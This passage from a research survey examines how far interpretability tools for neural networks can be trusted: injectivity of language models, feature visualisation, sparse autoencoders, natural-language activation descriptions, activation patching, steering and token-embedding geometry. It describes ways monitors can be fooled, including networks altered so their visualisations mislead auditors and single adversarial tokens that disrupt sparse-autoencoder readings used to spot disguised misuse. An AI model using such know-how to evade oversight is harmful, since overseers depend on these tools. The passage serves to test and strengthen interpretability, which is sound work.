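The proof treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. On a computer, weights can take only finitely many values, so training is no longer certain to avoid a set of measure zero. Von Strauss extended the theorem to other smooth training methods, including an idealised version of the widely used Adam, but not to low-precision training or gradient clipping, both of which are common. The evidence against collisions in real models therefore comes mainly from tests.

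Von Strauss ran such tests on up to 100,000 texts and found no collisions at ordinary precision or when he rounded the activations to 8 bits. With 4-bit activations, which allow only about 16 values, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs. Rounding activations can merge nearby states. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights instead, which only produces a slightly different model. Von Strauss's rounding was also cruder than necessary because he used one step size for a whole layer and set it by the layer's largest activation. A single extreme value therefore made the rounding coarser for all the others.

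He also divided the distance between the last-layer states of two prompts by the number of tokens in which they differ. The lowest ratios fell as prompts got longer, which he takes as a sign that the model is less sensitive to each change. But part of the decline comes from the division, because two unrelated texts differ at almost every position. The distance is therefore divided by about 16 for 16-token prompts and about 512 for 512-token prompts. The distance between nearest neighbours, relative to the size of the states, was fairly stable across prompt lengths.

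Exact collisions must exist among very long prompts, because there are more possible prompts than states. If Llama-3.1-8B stores each of the 4,096 numbers in the last token's state with 16 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different states. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by almost 2¹⁷. Prompts outnumber states beyond about 3,900 tokens, and the model accepts much longer prompts than that. Most of these prompts are gibberish, so the collisions need not involve anything a person would write. This count doesn't apply to SIPIT, because it uses the states at every position, and the number of states grows with the prompt.

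### Distinct prompts and shared meaning

Injectivity doesn't determine whether prompts with similar states have similar meanings. A table that assigned a random vector to every prompt would almost certainly be injective too, but the distances between its vectors would be unrelated to the prompts' meanings. In the example with w = 0.5001, the two closest representations belong to (1, 0) and (0, 2), which differ in both positions.

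There is some evidence that ordinary prompts with close hidden states have similar meanings. When Nikolaou and colleagues inspected the closest pairs in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they found nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only in the number of blank lines at the end. They saw no clearly different prompts that were comparably close. But they examined only a sample of existing texts. The near-collisions between unlike images came from searches designed to produce them, and inspecting a sample of photographs would probably not have revealed them either.

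The theorem also doesn't cover vectors that no prompt produces, which make up almost all of the latent space. The theorem depends on each token's embedding coming from a fixed list. If the embeddings could be any vectors, a two-token prompt would contain twice as many numbers as the last token's state, so collisions would be unavoidable, as they are for classifiers that compress images. Even at a single position, Słowikowski and Majewski's search sometimes found a vector that reproduced the observed state well but led to the wrong token. They take this as a sign that a vector some distance from the right token's embedding can still produce nearly the same hidden state.

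## Interpretability methods under small and adversarial perturbations

Interpretability methods try to explain what a network computes, often by searching for an unusual input or by changing activations directly. To draw conclusions from the results, researchers have to make assumptions about the latent space, for example that the network normally uses a direction if changing the activations along it changes the answer. These assumptions can fail for much the same reasons as the four claims about smoothness and meaning.

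### Feature visualisation

Researchers use feature visualisation to learn what a single unit responds to in ordinary photographs. They search for an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, as Engstrom's team did with robust networks. They assume that an artificial image and a photograph share some meaning if both activate the unit strongly.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its behaviour. They altered Inception-V1, an image classifier, so that the units in its last layer responded to photographs as before but had different visualisations. A unit that detects feathers, for example, could have a visualisation of a donut or the Mona Lisa. This is possible because a visualisation is made by searching for an image that strongly activates the unit, and the images produced during that search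 are easy to tell apart from photographs. A small classifier added to the network did so with 99.49% accuracy. The alteration lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different alteration gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation and left the accuracy unchanged.

A company could use such an alteration to mislead an outside auditor, but the alteration doesn't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are misleading. Geirhos and colleagues tested that on an unaltered Inception-V1, in which each last-layer unit stands for a known category. If the visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate the earlier layers much as photographs of cats do. The researchers scaled the similarity of activations so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories score 0.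 In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own category, and the scores rose only in the last third.

Low similarity in the earliest layers proves little, because those layers respond to simple patterns, and a useful visualisation need not contain the same ones as a photograph. The result for the middle layers matters more, because researchers often describe their units as detecting parts of objects. But the test covered only one standard network and one way of making visualisations. Robust networks, which tend to give more recognisable visualisations, might do better.

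More generally, a visualisation shows where a function is largest, which reveals little about its values elsewhere. For example, x¹⁰ and x^(1/10) both rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, so they have the same smallest and largest values in the same places. At x = 0.5, however, the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing a unit's smallest and largest values, and the images that produce them, is not enough to predict its response to other images, even if the function is known to be convex or always rising. If its Lipschitz constant is known to be small enough, one can at least tell whether a response is closer to the largest value or the smallest.

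### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers label each entry of a sparse autoencoder with a concept. For the list of active entries to explain what a language model is processing, similar texts should produce similar lists (input stability) and unrelated texts should produce different ones (shared meaning).

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested both by replacing or adding a single token. They measured the overlap between two texts as the share of most active entries the texts had in common. The texts included harmful and harmless requests, business and sports headlines, and positive and negative film reviews. Each test used 200 pairs of unrelated texts with an initial overlap below 30%, or 35% for the smallest model.

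On the language model Gemma2-9B, one adversarial token could reduce a text's overlap with its original version to 20–30%, or nearly double its overlap with an unrelated text. The attack could also change more than 60% of the individual entries it targeted, and about 90% when the goal was to switch off an active entry. It consistently failed to switch on the entries with the lowest activations, probably because many of these never respond to any text.

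Changing one token can change a text's meaning noticeably, especially in a headline of five to ten tokens. Li and colleagues therefore also asked another language model to replace one word with a synonym, in 50 different ways. The average overlap with the original text was 66% to 73%, depending on the model and the autoencoder, although none of the individual entries they tracked switched on or off. Some of the lost overlap may come from weakly active entries, which this measure counts as much as strong ones. Still, the best attacks brought the overlap with an unrelated text to within about 15 percentage points of the overlap after a synonym replacement.

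The team also checked whether the attacks had changed the language model's own activations. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect one property in the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attacks, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often, and the increase was below 2 points in nine of twelve tests. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely reflected the adversarial token.

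A sparse autoencoder computes its list of active features from the activations alone, so the activations must also have changed, in some way that the probes did not detect. The results show only that the list is much less stable than a probe for one broad property of the text.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the entries of autoencoders for image models to concepts that people had labelled, then changed specific attributes of the input. Autoencoders with more entries, and so a longer list of possible concepts, sometimes tracked these changes less well.

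### Descriptions in plain English

Some recent methods replace the list of concepts with a description in ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder consists of one language model trained to describe an activation in words and another trained to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the description replaces the compressed code of an ordinary autoencoder. The method assumes that a description good enough to rebuild an activation also explains it.

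Being able to rebuild an activation from its description doesn't show that the description is meaningful to people. One model could in principle give every activation a different nonsense phrase, and a second could rebuild each activation perfectly from its phrase. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts an early test by Chalnev, one of the method's inventors, in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev took the high score mainly as a sign that the reconstruction works, not that the descriptions are good.

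Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes descriptions of activations more useful for predicting what the model will do, but also adds details that the context doesn't support. Chen's alternative method models the range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single activation. In three families of language models, it kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of unsupported details.

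The describing model may also guess the surrounding text and ignore everything else in the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) checks its own, related method by keeping the candidate concepts fixed, swapping in a different activation and testing whether the ranking changes.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the descriptions still work after the model's weights change. It used twelve fine-tuned models, each trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. The describing models were trained only on the original versions, but they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The prompts asked for the secret word without containing it, so the describing models could not have copied it from the prompts.

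None of these figures measures how much a description changes after a small or adversarial change to the input. The one-token changes that Li's team used on sparse autoencoders would be one way to measure this. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that descriptions can be wrong even without an attack.

### Activation patching and dormant pathways

Activation patching changes a network's activations to find out which of them matter. Researchers run the network on input A, save some of the activations and insert them while the network processes input B. If the answer changes to the one for A, they conclude that the inserted activations carry the relevant information. A more precise version replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a direction v of length 1:

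h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)·v.

The result h′ mixes two natural activations, and the method assumes that the network treats the mixture much as it treats natural ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can fail. Their toy network turns a number x into the activations (x, 0, x) and then computes

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first activation varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the network normally uses only the third. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is the output that an input of 5 would produce, but the patch did not change the third activation. It activated a dormant pathway through h₂,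 and no input to this network could produce the activations (3, 2, 1).

#### The test on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". To do this, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model behave as if the names had appeared in the other order.

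They searched the hidden activations of an MLP (a block of ordinary layers inside the transformer) that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. They also searched the residual stream, the running total to which each part of the model adds its output. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% would leave the two names tied on average. For two of the patches, they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later steps. In the residual stream, this was the part that three attention heads central to the task cannot read.

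| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction, ineffective part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction, ineffective part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

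Removing the ineffective part of each direction leaves the one in the residual stream almost as effective, but the one in the MLP loses most of its effect. This is expected if the MLP direction combines an ineffective direction with a dormant one. Such combinations are easy to find in an MLP because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output.

The researchers also found directions in a larger model, GPT2-XL, that made it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These directions also stopped working when the researchers removed the ineffective part. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them.

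#### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They argue that removing the part of a direction that doesn't affect the output can make a good direction look like an illusion. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out the activation that the network uses. Only changes along (0, 2, 1) affect the output, so removing the ineffective part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

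The output is 1.8 only if we leave the shortened vector as it is. If we rescale it to a length of 1, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also leaves a vector along (0, 2, 1), so its output is also 5 with rescaling, and 2.6 without. The test therefore doesn't favour the good direction, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, where rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

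Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers in the MLP as a failure to find anything. They note that halving a preference may mean very little, since lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a model often spreads a signal over several components, so a component that removes half of the preference is important. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiment on facts, because each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts.

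When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search, patches in the residual stream changed 70% of answers and patches in the MLP changed 4%, so the two teams largely agree on the measurements. They disagree about whether the MLP result is an illusion or just reflects how the network represents information.

Two other results support the original warning without relying on the disputed test. Replacing the whole MLP activation did not reduce the model's preference for the correct name, so the MLP does not seem to pass on the order of the names in normal use. The search also found an even more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. A successful patch alone therefore does not show that a network has learned to use a direction.

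### Plateaus and sharp borders

Patching and similar methods also depend on how the model's output changes as its activations move between natural ones. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, measured this on the straight line between the activations of two prompts. They took the last token's activations after the first layer, A and B, replaced A with

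A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final activations moved.

When the prompts called for different next words, as in a pair ending with "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, jumped at some point on the line, and then barely changed again. When the last words were more alike, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a fairly steady rate. The researchers conclude that the latent space contains stable regions with sharp borders, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

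They also tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token passages from books. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights showed almost steady change. The regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a network, since a line that seemed to cross a single border changed the sign of hundreds or thousands of internal units.

Within a region, small changes to the activations have little effect on the output of the later layers. But the output does not change gradually along the path between two regions, so path coherence holds only in a weak sense. The evidence that regions correspond to meaning is also limited. In the examples, dissimilar prompts differ only in their last word, so the regions may reflect what word comes next more than what the text is about. Similar and dissimilar pairs also behaved more alike in larger Qwen2 models.

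Results were comparable in several other model families but not in Gemma. The measurements ran along lines between natural activations, so a stable region might still have a much closer border in some other direction, and an adversarial search could find that border.

### What the borders mean for steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, for example to make its answers more polite. It relies on two assumptions, that a direction has a similar effect from different starting points and that a longer vector has a stronger effect. Janiak and colleagues' results suggest that neither assumption always holds, though they did not test steering itself.

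Suppose a model's output depends on its position α along a line as

1 / (1 + exp(−40(α − 0.5))),

which is close to 0 on one side of 0.5 and close to 1 on the other. Adding 0.1 to a starting position of 0.2 leaves the output below 0.001. Adding the same amount to a starting position of 0.45 changes the output from 0.12 to 0.88. The same vector would have almost no effect on one prompt and a dramatic effect on another.

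A small steering vector may therefore point in a meaningful direction and still have no effect, if the activation stays inside its region. Lengthening the vector until the model's behaviour changes may move the activation far from any that a prompt would produce. As in the toy network, the change could then come from a pathway that the model does not normally use.

### Local dimension around tokens

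Explanations of language models sometimes assume that representations lie on a smooth manifold. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this assumption for token embeddings in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*. On a smooth manifold with evenly spread points, the number of neighbours within a distance r of a point is proportional to r^d, where d is the manifold's dimension. If doubling r gives eight times as many neighbours, d is 3. On a graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r, d is the slope.

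The team rejected the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changed significantly as r grew. They also tested a looser hypothesis, which allows the slope to fall with distance but not rise. A piece of string fits this one, since it is three-dimensional up close but looks like a line from further away.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tokens that reject a manifold | Tokens that reject the looser hypothesis, at small / large distances |
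|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 |
| Llemma7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 |
| Mistral7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 |
| Pythia6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at only about one token in a thousand, but a single irregular point is enough to rule out the strict version. The other tokens don't support the hypothesis, because the test can only reject it. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can only begin a word. Some of the tokens where the test rejects the looser hypothesis, such as "monitor", have several meanings. The results also depend on an assumption about curvature, since a sufficiently curved manifold could still fit the points. Such a manifold would be less useful to anyone who relies on smoothness.

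Robinson and colleagues predict that a model will respond less consistently to prompts that contain irregular tokens. They prove that under certain conditions the irregularities carry over to the output of a typical transformer, but they did not measure the responses of real models. A model can be injective even if its embedding space is irregular.

### Checks for interpretability claims

Comparing altered activations with those that ordinary inputs produce is a useful check. Makelov and colleagues did this for the MLP in GPT-2. The MLP's output normally differed only slightly between the two name orders, but after the patch it differed strongly and in the opposite direction. For steering, researchers could compare an altered activation's distance from the nearest natural activations with the usual distances between natural ones. An unusual distance would be a warning, but Sabour's altered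 images showed that a normal distance would not prove the activation is natural.

Comparing a result with random directions shows how much of it would occur by chance. In GPT-2, the direction the search found in the residual stream had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the relevant attention heads were most sensitive to. For two random directions, the similarity would be around 0.03. But when a direction comes from a search, comparing it with random directions is too easy a test, just as random noise is a weak test of a classifier's stability. Repeating the search on a network with random weights is a stricter control. People who label directions should also see some random ones, since Szegedy's team found that the top images for random directions looked meaningful too.

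For sparse autoencoders, the average-case results with synonyms matter more to a researcher exploring how a model handles ordinary text, while the results with adversarial tokens matter more to anyone monitoring a model for misuse that a user may be trying to disguise. The adversarial results still don't show the true worst case. Li and colleagues ran their attacks on a single graphics processor and expect a longer search to find more damaging changes.
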